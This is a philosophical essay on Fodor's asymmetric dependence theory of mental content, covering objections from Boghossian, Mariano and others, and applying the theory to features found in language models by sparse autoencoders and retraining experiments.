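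The more generous test that both mice and shrews passed leads to the same conclusion. A candidate passes against a rival when its own law breaks at a link the two share and the rival's law breaks at a link the candidate does not use. Mice fail against the mousey look because every link between the look and "M" is also in the chain from mice to "M". The look passes against both mice and shrews, since either animal can stop looking mousey without affecting what the look causes. Only the look passes against all its rivals.

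The mousey look could be the animal's visible shape and colouring, which is a distal property, or a pattern on the observer's retina. If it is the visible shape, "M" means something like mouse-shaped thing, which is distal but still the wrong content. But the shape causes "M" only by casting an image on the retina, and that image can occur without the shape, so the test that favoured the shape over the mouse also favours the image over the shape. On either reading, the shrew produces a true token of "M", so the mistake the theory was meant to explain disappears. If the animals also cause "M" by sound or smell, no single look is the base, and the choice is again between a disjunction of projections and no content at all.

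In Fodor's theory, the disjunction problem and the distality problem are more closely connected than in the probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober examined. To keep foxes out of the content of "X", he has to suppose that dogs lose their power to cause "X" because the observer stops responding to doggish looks. To keep the doggish image out, he has to exclude the case in which dogs lose that power because their looks change. Both steps need a reason why the law for dogs must fail because of a change in the observer rather than in the dogs. The natural reason is that a change in how dogs look would not change what "X" means, but Fodor cannot appeal to this, because the dependence is supposed to determine what "X" means.

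## Can the dependence be explained without assuming what the symbol means?

Fodor held that, in general, when we suppose a law fails, we should keep everything else as much like the actual world as possible. On the possible-worlds reading, dogs lose their power to cause "X" in whatever way they lose it in the nearest worlds where they lack it. The observer's symbol can mean dog only if a world in which she no longer responds to doggish looks and sounds is nearer than one in which she responds as before but dogs no longer produce those looks and sounds. The theory therefore needs a measure of distance between worlds that does not depend on what "X" means, because the theory uses those distances to determine what "X" means.

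### Can one count the changes?

Fodor explained what he meant by a near world in an answer to Ned Block, which Mariano quotes. Block had pointed out that the word "cow" might have meant tree. In a world where it does, trees cause people to use the word and cows do not, so other things' causing the word does not seem to depend on cows causing it. Fodor said that the dependence holds all else being equal, but all else is not equal in Block's world. To reach that world, we must suppose that cows do not cause the word and, independently, that trees do. A world that needs only the first supposition is nearer, and Fodor assumed that nothing else would cause the word there either.

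Mariano thought this answer begged the question because it assumes that trees do not already cause the word independently of cows. He imagines remembering a tree with the word "cow" carved into its bark, so that trees now make him produce the word. If cows stopped causing it, trees would still do so, and we need no extra assumption to reach this result. The example suits a written word better than a pattern of firing, which can't be carved into bark. But Fodor does assume which other connections would disappear along with the one between cows and the word, and that is the point in dispute.

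Counting suppositions also fails to distinguish the dog from its retinal image. We need one supposition to describe the observer no longer responding to doggish looks, and one to describe dogs no longer having them. If she also recognizes dogs by their bark and smell, each case needs two more suppositions. Fodor has to say how large each change is, as well as how many there are.

Dogs can lose their power to cause "X" without any change in dogs, though altering every dog in the world may be a larger change than altering one brain. Suppose the observer's cornea, the clear front of the eye, becomes misshapen, so that dogs cast smeared images on her retina. If only sight can trigger "X" in her, dogs no longer cause it. The retinal image that dogs used to produce would still cause "X" if something else produced it, such as a drawing distorted to compensate for the cornea's new shape.

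| Change | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Does a fox at dusk still cause "X"? | Does the doggish image still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer's brain stops responding to the image | No | No | No |
| Dogs come to look like sheep | No | Yes | Yes |
| The observer's cornea becomes misshapen | No | No | Yes |

The misshapen cornea is a small physical change, and it is a change in the observer, so a rule that allows changes only to the thinker does not exclude it. A fox would cast a smeared image too, so foxes would stop causing "X" along with dogs, as Fodor needs. But the law connecting doggish images to "X" would still hold when the law for dogs failed. If the nearest world in which dogs do not cause "X" is of this kind, the theory can explain why "X" does not mean dog-or-fox but not why it does not mean doggish image.

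Fodor could say that a bad cornea merely interferes with the law for dogs, the way tall grass interferes with seeing a mouse. But this is hard to maintain, because the cornea is part of the mechanism by which dogs cause "X", and on Greenberg's account of such laws, removing part of the mechanism removes the law. Anyone who says the law for dogs survives a bad cornea would also need to explain why it doesn't survive damage further in, at the neurons that respond to the image.

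### Water and XYZ

Fodor discussed the distance between possible worlds in the case of water and XYZ, a look-alike that the woman on Earth with the symbol "W" cannot tell from water. The requirement of actual history would not exclude XYZ from the content of "W" if some had got into her surroundings, and Fodor later dropped that requirement anyway. He therefore needs the world in which only water causes "W" to be nearer to the actual world than the world in which only XYZ does.

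His argument, which Boghossian quotes, starts from the fact that she must be able to distinguish the liquids infallibly in either world. One could give her this ability with instruments that people do not have, or by making the molecules visible to the naked eye. She would then use "W" for water alone, because she is already disposed to apply it only to what is of the same kind as the local samples. To make her use "W" for XYZ instead, one would have to change that disposition as well. The XYZ world therefore needs one more change than the water world, and is further away.

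Boghossian asks "closer with respect to what?" and denies that the changes needed for "W" to follow water alone are the same as those needed for it to follow XYZ alone. In each case the liquid must have some detectable feature that nothing else shares, and how hard this is to bring about depends on the liquid's chemistry as well as on her senses. He imagines that a tiny change to some tissue in the nostrils would make XYZ smell foul wherever it occurred. Water might have no scent even to the altered nose, and she might still confuse it with other liquids, so making water infallibly detectable could require many changes to her and her surroundings.

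| World | Change that makes the liquid detectable | Change in her disposition to use "W" |
|---|---|---|
| Only water causes "W" | Large | None |
| Only XYZ causes "W" | Small | Small |

Fodor's count of changes favours water, with one change against two, but two small changes may well amount to less than one large change. Counting would give the right answer if all changes, whether physical or of intention, had equal weight. However, a measure that gives intentions this special standing uses intentional terms, which Fodor's project forbids.

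Fodor anticipated part of this. He agreed that the disposition that must change is an intention to use "W" for a kind of stuff, but said that one need not mention that it is an intention in order to say that more things have to change. This answers an objection to his wording but not Boghossian's objection, because the extra change settles the matter only if the other changes cancel out. If they don't, someone has to say how much the change in disposition counts. Physically, that change might involve only a few connections between neurons, and nothing in physics explains why altering those should count for more than rebuilding the woman's sense organs.

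Boghossian chose the chemistry of XYZ to suit his argument. This hardly weakens the argument, because Fodor offered a sufficient condition for meaning, which has to give the right answer whatever the chemistry. It is hard to believe that what the woman is thinking about depends on whether some liquid would smell bad to someone with a slightly different nose. Boghossian concluded that Fodor's theory is false if one measures distance in physical terms, and not naturalistic if one measures it in terms that make the theory true.

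In a further case, he made the liquids impossible for people to tell apart. A substance he calls ABC differs in kind from water, but the difference shows only in gravitational fields as strong as those inside black holes, where no human could survive long enough to measure it. If lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC, then ABC sometimes causes tokens of "W" and so meets the requirement of actual history. But a person could never reach circumstances in which water would cause "W" and ABC would not.

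Intuitively, "W" still means water. Boghossian relies here on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's account of natural kind words, on which such a word refers to the kind that makes up most of the local samples. ABC is an impurity in water, as iron pyrites is in gold. Fodor's condition cannot give this result, because no accessible world has the law for one liquid without the law for the other. Fodor could allow worlds that break the laws of physics, as he already allowed worlds that break the laws of psychology. He would then have to say whether it takes a smaller change to physics to make water detectable or to make ABC detectable, which is an even less plausible basis for the meaning of "W" than the woman's nose.

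*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) reports that by 1994 Fodor preferred to say that Twin Earth cases do not occur in our world or in any world with similar laws, and that psychology need not concern itself with more remote worlds. The paper says he might well be right. His claim keeps liquids invented by philosophers out of the content of "W", but it has no bearing on retinal images, which occur in our world every time someone sees a dog.

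Dretske's theory faced a comparable difficulty. Cohen reports that Loewer, in a 1983 paper and in *From Information to Intentionality* (1987), raised problems about how to interpret the probabilities in Dretske's definition of information. If the probability of 1 that Dretske required is just the proportion of past tokens that dogs have caused, "X" could carry the information by luck, because no fox happened to come by. If the probability also covers what might have happened, a theorist has to say which possibilities count, and whether a fox in the next county is one of them. Loewer's objections do not apply directly to Fodor, whose condition contains no probabilities, but Fodor has to settle the range of relevant possibilities by the distance between worlds.

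### Does the dependence come from the meaning?

Critics have also asked why the dependence should hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this kind of objection to Seager (1993), Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995) and Gibson (1996). A token of "X" is some set of neurochemical events, and many natural causes ought to be able to produce events of that sort. Why, then, would foxes be able to produce them only because dogs can? The obvious answer is that "X" means dog, and the observer applies it to a fox only when she mistakes the fox for a dog. But this answer assumes the meaning of "X", which Fodor wanted to derive from the dependence.

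The circularity charge differs from the objections about electrodes, mousey looks and XYZ. According to those objections, the dependence does not hold, so dogs are not the dependence base and the theory assigns the wrong content or none. A critic who makes the circularity charge can accept that everything depends on dogs in just the way Fodor says, but argues that this dependence would be a consequence of meaning and could not be what meaning consists in.

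A condition can be sufficient for something without explaining it. If someone who has never had a measles vaccine has antibodies to the virus, that is good enough evidence that they have had measles, but the measles caused the antibodies. A symbol's asymmetric dependence might likewise be a result of its meaning. Every symbol that met Fodor's condition would then have the meaning he assigns it, and there would be no counterexamples. But the condition would not make the link between physical facts and meaning intelligible, which Boghossian requires, and Cummins's complaint that Fodor's conditionals explain nothing would still apply.

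The two complaints support each other. If we describe the observer in purely physical terms, it becomes doubtful that foxes, questions and images would stop causing "X" if dogs did. If we describe her as thinking about dogs, the dependence becomes plausible, but only because of that description. The question about Fido is an example. She has a stored link between her symbol for Fido and "X", and a computational psychologist can explain how the question produces "X" through that link without mentioning what either symbol means. Nothing in that explanation implies that the link would stop working if dogs could no longer cause "X". The natural reason to think it would is that the question could not remind her of dogs if she had no way of thinking about them, but that reason assumes that "X" is her way of thinking about them.

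### Replies to the charge

Fodor's remark about intentions suggests one reply. A theory can state its condition without semantic terms even if the states that make the condition true have content. The dependence might hold because of the speaker's intentions, and the condition would still mention only causes and laws.

The reply works well for words. An English speaker intends to use "water" for one kind of stuff, and this intention could explain why her other uses of the word depend on water. The explanation is not circular, because the intention gets its content from her thoughts and not from the English word. The reply works badly for the symbols in which she thinks, because on Fodor's view an intention is itself made of such symbols. An intention to apply "W" only to the kind of stuff found in local lakes needs symbols for kinds and for lakes, if not "W" itself, and those symbols must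 already mean something. To avoid a regress, Fodor would have to describe the disposition as a bare physical arrangement, and he would then have to say how much weight to give a change in that arrangement.

A more promising reply is to find a physical cause for the dependence, case by case. Foxes cause "X" in the lawn observer through the same response to doggish looks as dogs do, so damage to that response stops both. This explains, without reference to meaning, why foxes would stop causing "X" if dogs did. It is harder to explain why dogs would still cause "X" if foxes stopped, because she might in principle learn to tell the two apart and then keep "X" for foxes. But suppose that whenever a fox has caused "X", it would have stopped doing so if it had come nearer, whereas a dog would have gone on causing it. That is a fact about how her brain responds to light. It makes the world in which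 only dogs cause "X" quite near, since there she always gets a close look, and the world in which only foxes do remote.

This may be the best non-semantic explanation available for the asymmetry between dogs and foxes. It faces a worry already raised about theories of normal conditions, because moving closer is a good way to find out about dogs but not about everything. But the theorist does not have to call a close look normal. It is enough that stepping closer is a small physical change that has different effects in the two cases.

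The explanation does not extend to the retinal image. As a dog comes nearer, larger and sharper doggish images replace earlier ones, but the observer never sees the dog without an image. Her responses to further looks therefore distinguish dogs from foxes but not dogs from the images by which she sees them. The explanation also does not extend to water and XYZ, which look alike from any distance. The asymmetry has a plausible physical explanation only where the rival is a different animal that starts a different causal chain.

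Warfield's amendments to Fodor's conditions do not answer the circularity charge either. Even if Adams and Aizawa's reply had failed, the amendments would have changed only which symbols meet the conditions, and the charge concerns why a symbol would meet them. Adding a condition does not explain why the dependence holds, unless that condition is itself the explanation.

### Where else might the theory assume meaning?

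Some critics argue that Fodor's theory presupposes meaning even before it reaches the dependence. In a paper in Loewer and Rey's *Meaning in Mind* (1991), a collection of critical papers on Fodor's work with his replies, Lynne Rudder Baker asked, as Mariano reports, how Fodor could specify the type of token that his law about cats is supposed to connect with cats. He cannot specify it as "tokens that mean cat", so he must identify it in some other way. Mariano adds that a single property normally has many effects. Horses may cause tokens of the cow-symbol as well as the horse-symbol, and Fodor's condition compares the causes of one symbol, so it does not determine which symbol to start with.

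Fodor has a fair answer when the symbol is a pattern of firing. He can apply the condition to every physical type and see which types meet it, so he does not have to choose the right one beforehand. But this assumes that the firings are already sorted into types. Neurons will not fire in exactly the same way each time the observer sees a dog, so a theorist has to decide which firings belong to one type. If the grouping is fine enough, the firings that dogs cause may fall into a different type from those that foxes cause, and then no token is an error, while a coarse enough grouping may put thoughts of wolves in the same type as thoughts of dogs. Grouping the firings by what they represent would settle the matter, but it would bring in meaning before the condition had been applied. Grouping them by their further effects in the brain would avoid this, if those effects sort the firings to match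 ordinary judgments about what the observer is thinking.

The notion of applying a symbol raises a similar doubt. Fodor needs it to distinguish a mistaken thought of a dog from one that a question prompts. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued that this notion depends on the concepts it was meant to help explain. Applying a symbol to an animal seems to involve thinking something about that animal, and "about" is the relation the theory is meant to explain. The dependence requirement does not use the notion of application, so this doubt affects Fodor's account of error more than his account of what "X" means.

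### Dividing the problem

Fish (2000), in *Asymmetry in Action*, regarded the objection that the theory begs the question as perhaps the most significant it had met. He argued that one promising reply would not succeed because Fodor had tried to solve every problem facing a naturalistic theory at once. He suggested that asymmetric dependence might still make an attractive theory of content if its defenders chose carefully which problems to address and took them in order.

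In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argued that Fodor's conditions are not both sufficient and naturalistic. They also argued that the disjunction problem is a cluster of problems that need not have a single solution. An account of error, for example, would not by itself explain how thinking about westerns can lead to a thought of horses. They warned that philosophers who assume one solution must cover all of these problems may fail to recognise a good solution to one of them.

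The physical explanation of the asymmetry between dogs and foxes gives some support to this advice. It could be part of a theory that used asymmetric dependence only to choose among distal causes and excluded proximal causes by some other means. Boghossian's working version of the theory, which compares distal causes only with one another, has this form.

In one case, Fodor himself used both causal laws and a thinker's inferences to determine what a symbol means. A rabbit and an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on the animal, are always present together, so causal laws cannot distinguish a symbol for one from a symbol for the other. According to Brook and Stainton, Fodor proposed in 1994 to distinguish them by the inferences the thinker accepts. Nothing is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit, but an ear is part of both. Someone whose symbols stood for parts would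 therefore sometimes accept that a thing is "a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit", while someone whose symbols stood for whole rabbits and whole front halves would not.

The same remedy would favour the dog over the retinal image only if something else had already given one of the observer's other symbols a distal content. When she shuts her eyes, the image goes, but she presumably still accepts that the dog is on the lawn, which suggests that "X" is not about the image. The inference also uses her symbols for staying, for the lawn and for shutting one's eyes, however, and a critic can reinterpret those as well. On the proximal reading, she accepts that a doggish image will return, against a lawnish background, once certain sensations from her eyelids have stopped. That reading is laborious, but it fits the same pattern of acceptance.

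## What does the condition say about a feature in a text-trained network?

The assumption that dogs affect a thinker by a single route is unrealistic for ordinary observers but nearly true of a language model, a network of artificial neurons trained mainly to predict how text continues. If a model receives nothing but text, dogs can affect it only through what people write.

### From the dog to the feature

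A program first splits a model's input text into text tokens, which include whole words, parts of words such as "-ing" and punctuation marks (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The network converts each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and recalculates the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, the vector for one text token can draw on the text tokens before it, so "bark" can end up with a different vector in a passage about trees than in one about dogs. The network's activations are the temporary numbers that a particular text produces. Its weights are the lasting numbers, set during training, that determine which activations any text will produce.

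A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some recognizable kind of input. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite each activation vector h as a short sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction in h, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a few hundred features out of some 10,000 to 100,000 are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one interpretable condition, and they check this by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 34 million units, in which just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own units. It also cautions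 that some features may not represent anything.

Let "X" now be a feature that is active when a model processes text about dogs. Suppose a dog chases a postman, and a neighbour who sees it types a complaint into a chatbot. The program divides her complaint into tokens, the early layers process them, and "X" becomes active in a later layer. The dog is the distal cause, and the token sequence takes the place of the retinal image. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) similarly compares a model's world of text to the echolocation of bats and the magnetic sense of migratory birds.

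We can call this the input chain. A training chain also connects dogs with "X". Over many years dogs led people to write about them, the writing went into the training data, and training adjusted the weights until the network had a feature of this kind. The training chain explains why the network has "X", while the input chain explains why "X" is active on a given occasion.

### Causal theories already applied to language models

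Most authors who apply causal theories to language models rely on the causal chain that runs through training. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, come closest to Fodor. They summarize his theory in a footnote, with the example of painted mules that cause someone's zebra-symbol only because zebras do. They then consider the objection that cats never act directly on a language model. They reply that cats cause text about cats and this text causes the activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. They do not ask there which link the others depend on. This matters because the same chain also runs from text about cats to the activations.

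Others start from Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to a thing because a chain of speakers leads back to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) extends this view to AI systems, and Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* uses it to argue that language models' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that the strings a model receives have natural histories, which may be enough to connect its words to the world. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument because a model's uses of names are not connected to human communication chains, but it allows that the outputs can have meaning in another way.

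In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two requirements for an internal state to refer. The state must have a causal-informational relation to something in the world, perhaps a long and indirect one, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the distality problem and recommend theories based on function.

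Fodor's condition cannot use the training chain as most of these accounts do, because the dependence has to hold among present laws. A network's training is over by the time the network is in use, like the pairings of food and bell in Pavlov's experiments. No one seems to have published an application of asymmetric dependence itself to a language model, so the one below is worked out here from Fodor's requirements, and none of these authors has defended it.

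### The requirements in a fixed network

Once training is over, a network's weights are fixed, so the same sequence of text tokens produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences. Anyone with access to the weights can find out which activations a sequence produces by running the network on it, which nobody can do with a brain.

Fodor's first requirement is a law that dogs cause "X". Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that causal accounts of this kind face an obstacle because people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so words and the things they stand for frequently occur apart. This is a serious problem for a theory based on correlation, but less so for Fodor, whose laws concern what dogs have the power to do and who expected symbols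 to have many other causes.

A greater difficulty is that a dog can affect the network only if somebody writes about it. On Greenberg's account, such a law does not exist without its mechanism, which here includes a person. We can still grant Fodor the law for a network that people type into, just as we can grant that galaxies cause an astronomer's thoughts only with the help of a telescope. The actual-history requirement is then easy to meet, since users of popular chatbots have surely described real dogs to them.

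The dependence requirement causes the trouble. The table compares dogs with two later links in the input chain: text about dogs and the token sequences that now activate "X".

| Change | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Does text about dogs still cause "X"? | Do the old sequences still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write only about imaginary dogs | No | Yes | Yes |
| People adopt an entirely new vocabulary for dogs | No | No | Yes |
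| The weights change, so that the old sequences have no effect on "X" | No | No | No |

The law for dogs depends asymmetrically on the law for text about dogs, which depends asymmetrically on the laws for the sequences. This is the single-route argument again, with text in place of the retinal image. As before, one can object that only changes inside the thinker should count, which here means changes to the weights. All three laws then fail together, and the theory gives "X" no content. If the weights are held fixed, only the top two rows remain, and the sequences still cause "X" whatever happens to dogs and writers.

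A human observer would eventually learn the new vocabulary and stop responding to the old words as before. A fixed network does not learn in this way, so unless a prompt explains the new words, it stays indefinitely in the position the observer was in on the morning after dogs changed their looks. One could also consider a network trained on the new vocabulary, but that would address retraining rather than the laws of the existing network.

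Networks also make a far-fetched objection to Fodor practical. The electrode that makes someone think of a dog was mostly hypothetical, and Fodor could say that only actual causes matter. But researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks, editing an activation by hand to see whether the output changes, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain. Once someone has switched "X" on in this way, "X" has an actual cause that doesn't depend on dogs, so dogs no longer meet the dependence requirement. A defender could say that the researcher intervened on one copy of the network while the neighbour's complaint went to another. Whether that helps depends on whether two copies with identical weights count as one thinker, a question Fodor didn't have to settle for human beings.

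### String, word, topic or dog?

The candidates for the content of "X" include a string of letters, a word, a topic of text, and dogs. Some invented inputs show how far one can distinguish these candidates by checking when "X" is active.

| Text | Contains the string "dog"? | Uses the word "dog"? | Is about a dog? | Did a dog prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay on religious dogma | Yes | No | No | No |
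| A forecast for "the dog days of summer" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A vet's note on a limping spaniel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A French story about an invented dog | No | No | Yes | No |
| A walker's report of a "dog" that was really a fox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If "X" is active on the bottom three texts and inactive on the top two, it follows the topic and not the string or the word. But no pattern of activity could show that it follows dogs and not the topic. Suppose the walker files the same report of a dog on two mornings, once after seeing a dog and once after mistaking a fox for one. The network receives the same tokens both times, so its activations are identical. The topic is therefore a more proximal candidate than dogs for what "X" means, as the doggish image was a more proximal candidate than the dog. If "X" means dog, its activation on the report about the fox is false. If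 "X" means text about dogs, the activation is correct and only the walker has made a mistake.

Fodor could exclude the topic as the content of "X" because a text activates "X" through its tokens, not through being about dogs. If a monkey typed the vet's note by accident, the note would still activate "X". The same reasoning excluded "projection of a dog" as the content of the observer's symbol. But excluding the topic leaves the individual sequences as candidates, and they depend on dogs even less than the topic does.

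### Evidence from varied inputs

Some features respond to little more than strings. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear when researchers train a new autoencoder from a different random start with features that do not. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. If a feature responds only to one text token, the single-route argument applies to it without idealization.

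Paraphrase is a more demanding test of whether a feature follows something beyond wording. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to features associated with five personality traits. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, reword 500 pairs of texts for each trait while keeping the meaning. A feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the reworded positive texts and 20 of the negative ones. A feature for openness separated the two sides less well, with 208 and 113. The better results are hard to explain by particular strings, although the rewording may well have left some telltale words in place.

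Rewording can also switch a feature off. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples in which a feature ranked 128th in strength for one text and between 134th and 223rd for its paraphrase. In one example, a sentence about the band BIGBANG, the rank fell to 155th. An autoencoder that kept only the top 128 would keep the feature for the original and set it to zero for the paraphrase. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

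They do raise a problem for applying Fodor's condition, because we have to know what counts as an occurrence of "X" before we can ask what causes it. If researchers settle this by choosing a cut-off, they also settle part of what "X" can mean. Sets of features may be no more reliable as a guide. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when the meaning of a text is changed in controlled ways, the set of active features does not change in step with human judgments of how far the concept has changed.

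Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages used nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing appearing in the later layers.

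However, a feature that responds across languages does not always follow a subject. *LangFIR* (2026) shows two such features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One was active almost everywhere, with a density of 88.0%, and the other responded to headings and punctuation. It is also hard to say how common shared features are. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counted 503 language-shared features out of 2 million in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, but its method selects for features tied to the identity of a language, so the count probably leaves out most features for subjects such as dogs.

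Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied faces drawn with keyboard characters and faces described in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. They removed every comment that might identify the parts. A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on prose about eyes in several languages was also active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing. An "@" sign activated it only when earlier lines had begun a face, and an SVG circle activated it only after a larger circle for the head. Strings with almost nothing in common can thus activate the same feature, depending on the context. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar describe these case studies as preliminary.

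In code for a picture of a dog, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to a curve that formed the mouth. When Tarng and colleagues moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. This seems like an error, similar to mistaking the fox for a dog at dusk. But the observer on the lawn could look more closely, and then foxes stopped causing her symbol while dogs still caused it. Changing the order of lines in the code doesn't give a better or worse view of the dog. The feature responds most strongly to the mouth in one order and to the collar in another, so Fodor would need a reason, independent of what the feature means, to treat the first order as the one that matters.

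Fodor's defence of distal content needs many routes from dogs to "X", and the variety of inputs provides them. Suppose that researchers removed the network's response to English words for dogs and left its response to French ones intact. Dogs could still activate "X" through French writers, so the law for dogs does not depend on the law for any particular string. But text about dogs could still activate "X" by the same routes. Paraphrases, translations and drawings are therefore evidence against strings or words being the content, but they cannot favour dogs over the topic of dogs, because they are all text.

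In a model that takes images as well as text, a dog can activate a feature through a camera, so the topic of a text no longer lies on every route to the feature. Goldstein and Levinstein think that such inputs provide a form of sensory grounding. Under Fodor's condition, though, the model is then like the observer who both sees and hears dogs, and the same dilemma arises. Coelho Mollo and Millière, starting from a different theory, also deny that images are enough, since a model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels.

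Agreement between different models would not settle the matter either. Landau and Keren discuss the proposal that large models develop similar internal patterns because there is one reality for them to represent. The comparisons used to support this proposal measure whether inputs that produce similar patterns in one model also do so in another, which leaves open what either model represents. Landau and Keren add that many of the reported similarities disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger models.

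### Does the list have to be open?

Fodor answered the proximal reading by arguing that the projections through which cows cause cow-thoughts form an open disjunction, but a network's possible inputs form a closed one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten tokens, and about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of a thousand tokens. Real models accept much longer inputs, but any limit on length makes the list finite. Background theory seemed to keep extending the list for the farmer and the vet, but it can't do so for a fixed network, because whatever the network has learned is already in its weights and anything else that could affect "X" has to appear in the sequence. If a prompt announces that "blick" is a new word for dogs, for example, that announcement is part of the input.

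Nobody could write the list out. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ sequences a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years for the ten-position case. But the weights still specify the list, because they define a calculation that takes the numbers for a sequence and returns the strength of "X". The list contains every sequence for which that strength is above a certain threshold. If Fodor's reply depends on the proximal causes being impossible to specify, it fails for a fixed network.

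The reply does not need the list to be open, because Fodor can still say, as with the human observer's list, that the items share no property that could figure in a law. But the sequences do share a property, since the network's calculation gives the same result for all of them. This property is complicated and of no interest outside the network, but Fodor's laws concern the symbols of individual thinkers, so they need not be of general interest. The link between the property and "X" can also be tested on sequences that nobody has entered before. If that link counts as a law, it is the dependence base, and "X" means a proximal property that no human concept matches. If it does not, the sequences that have actually activated "X" remain as separate causes, none of which depends on dogs, and "X" means nothing.

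A defender of Fodor might appeal to the variety of the sequences. The vet's note, the French story and a dog drawn in keyboard characters have no string in common, and the obvious explanation of why one feature responds to all of them is that people use them all to describe or depict dogs. A sceptic can reply that the inputs may belong together only because similar text surrounds them, since training places text tokens that occur in similar contexts near one another, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) judges the evidence about language models to be consistent with states tuned to such regularities rather than to content. The two explanations are compatible, since similar text may surround these inputs because people use them to write about dogs. But both describe how the network came to have "X", and to use either, the defender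 would have to say what "X" would respond to if the training text had been different.

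## Can counterfactuals about a network's training inputs be evaluated?

Researchers can rerun much of a language model's training, which nobody can do with an observer's childhood. They can train a new network without text about dogs and see whether it develops anything like "X". This answers one reading of the question of what would happen if dogs had no connection with "X", but Fodor's condition concerns a different reading.

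### Four suppositions

Dog-text is text about dogs, and fox-text is text about foxes. Supposing that the connection between dogs and "X" fails could mean any of four things.

| What one supposes | What stays the same | How to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network receives a different input | The weights | Run the network |
| Someone changes a weight or removes a component | The training history | Edit a copy of the network and run it |
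| The network trained on different text | The training procedure | Retrain if that is affordable, and otherwise estimate |
| Dogs no longer give rise to dog-text | The way networks learn from text | Imagine what people would write instead |

Testing a new input takes almost no compute, since a fixed network only has to run on it once. Editing the network takes little more, because a researcher can set one unit's output to zero and run the same texts again. The result is exact, but the researcher has to choose the edit. One edit might remove the response to English words for dogs, and another might cut off everything that feeds into "X".

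Some edits to a trained network use training text, so they look like changes to its training history. *DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping networks from learning medical knowledge, compares interventions before and after training. Filtering removes medical documents from the training corpus. Gradient ascent adjusts a trained network's weights until it predicts medical documents badly. Only filtering shows what a network would be like if it had never read those documents.

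Fodor requires the dependence between laws to be synchronic, so new inputs and edits are relevant to his theory because they test the dispositions that the network has now. Training on different text changes how the network came to have its dispositions. If a network trained without dog-text has no "X", that shows where "X" came from, just as Pavlov's pairing of the bell with food shows how the bell came to cause salivation. It does not show which of the present laws depend on which others.

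If dogs stopped giving rise to dog-text tomorrow, the trained network would respond to the old sequences as before. If they had never given rise to it, the training text would have been different, and evaluating the counterfactual would require working out what people would have written. No experiment can show this for the real world, but a researcher can test the supposition in an artificial one. If a program simulates a village and writes up what happens there, the researcher can delete the dogs, run the program again and train a network on the new text.

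Accounts that base content on learning depend on what would have happened if the training text had been different. Fodor's objection to Dretske was about a fox that might have wandered past during training. With a network, one can add examples of the missing case to the corpus and train again. The selection requirement of Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggests that a state would not have arisen, or not in the same form, if the text had lacked the relevant information.

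### Training again on different text

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat training as a function. Let w be a list with one number for each training text, 1 if the corpus includes the text and 0 if it does not. Let A(w) be the network that training on that corpus produces, and let φ be some measurement of a network, such as how strongly "X" responds to the vet's note. Then

f(w) = φ(A(w)),

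and the effect of leaving out some texts is the difference between f for the reduced corpus and f for the full one.

A complication is that training involves chance. A network starts from random weights and reads the texts in a random order, and the program derives both from a number called the seed. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds give different networks. If f̂(w) is a prediction of the result, Ilyas and Engstrom divide its average squared error into two parts:

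E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

E is the average over seeds. A better prediction can reduce the first part to zero. The second part is the spread between runs, which no prediction from the corpus can remove.

A researcher can therefore ask what networks trained without dog-text would be like on average, or what this particular network would have been like. To estimate the average, researchers train many networks on each corpus. To study the particular network, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed so that only the text differs, which is closer to looking for the nearest possible world.

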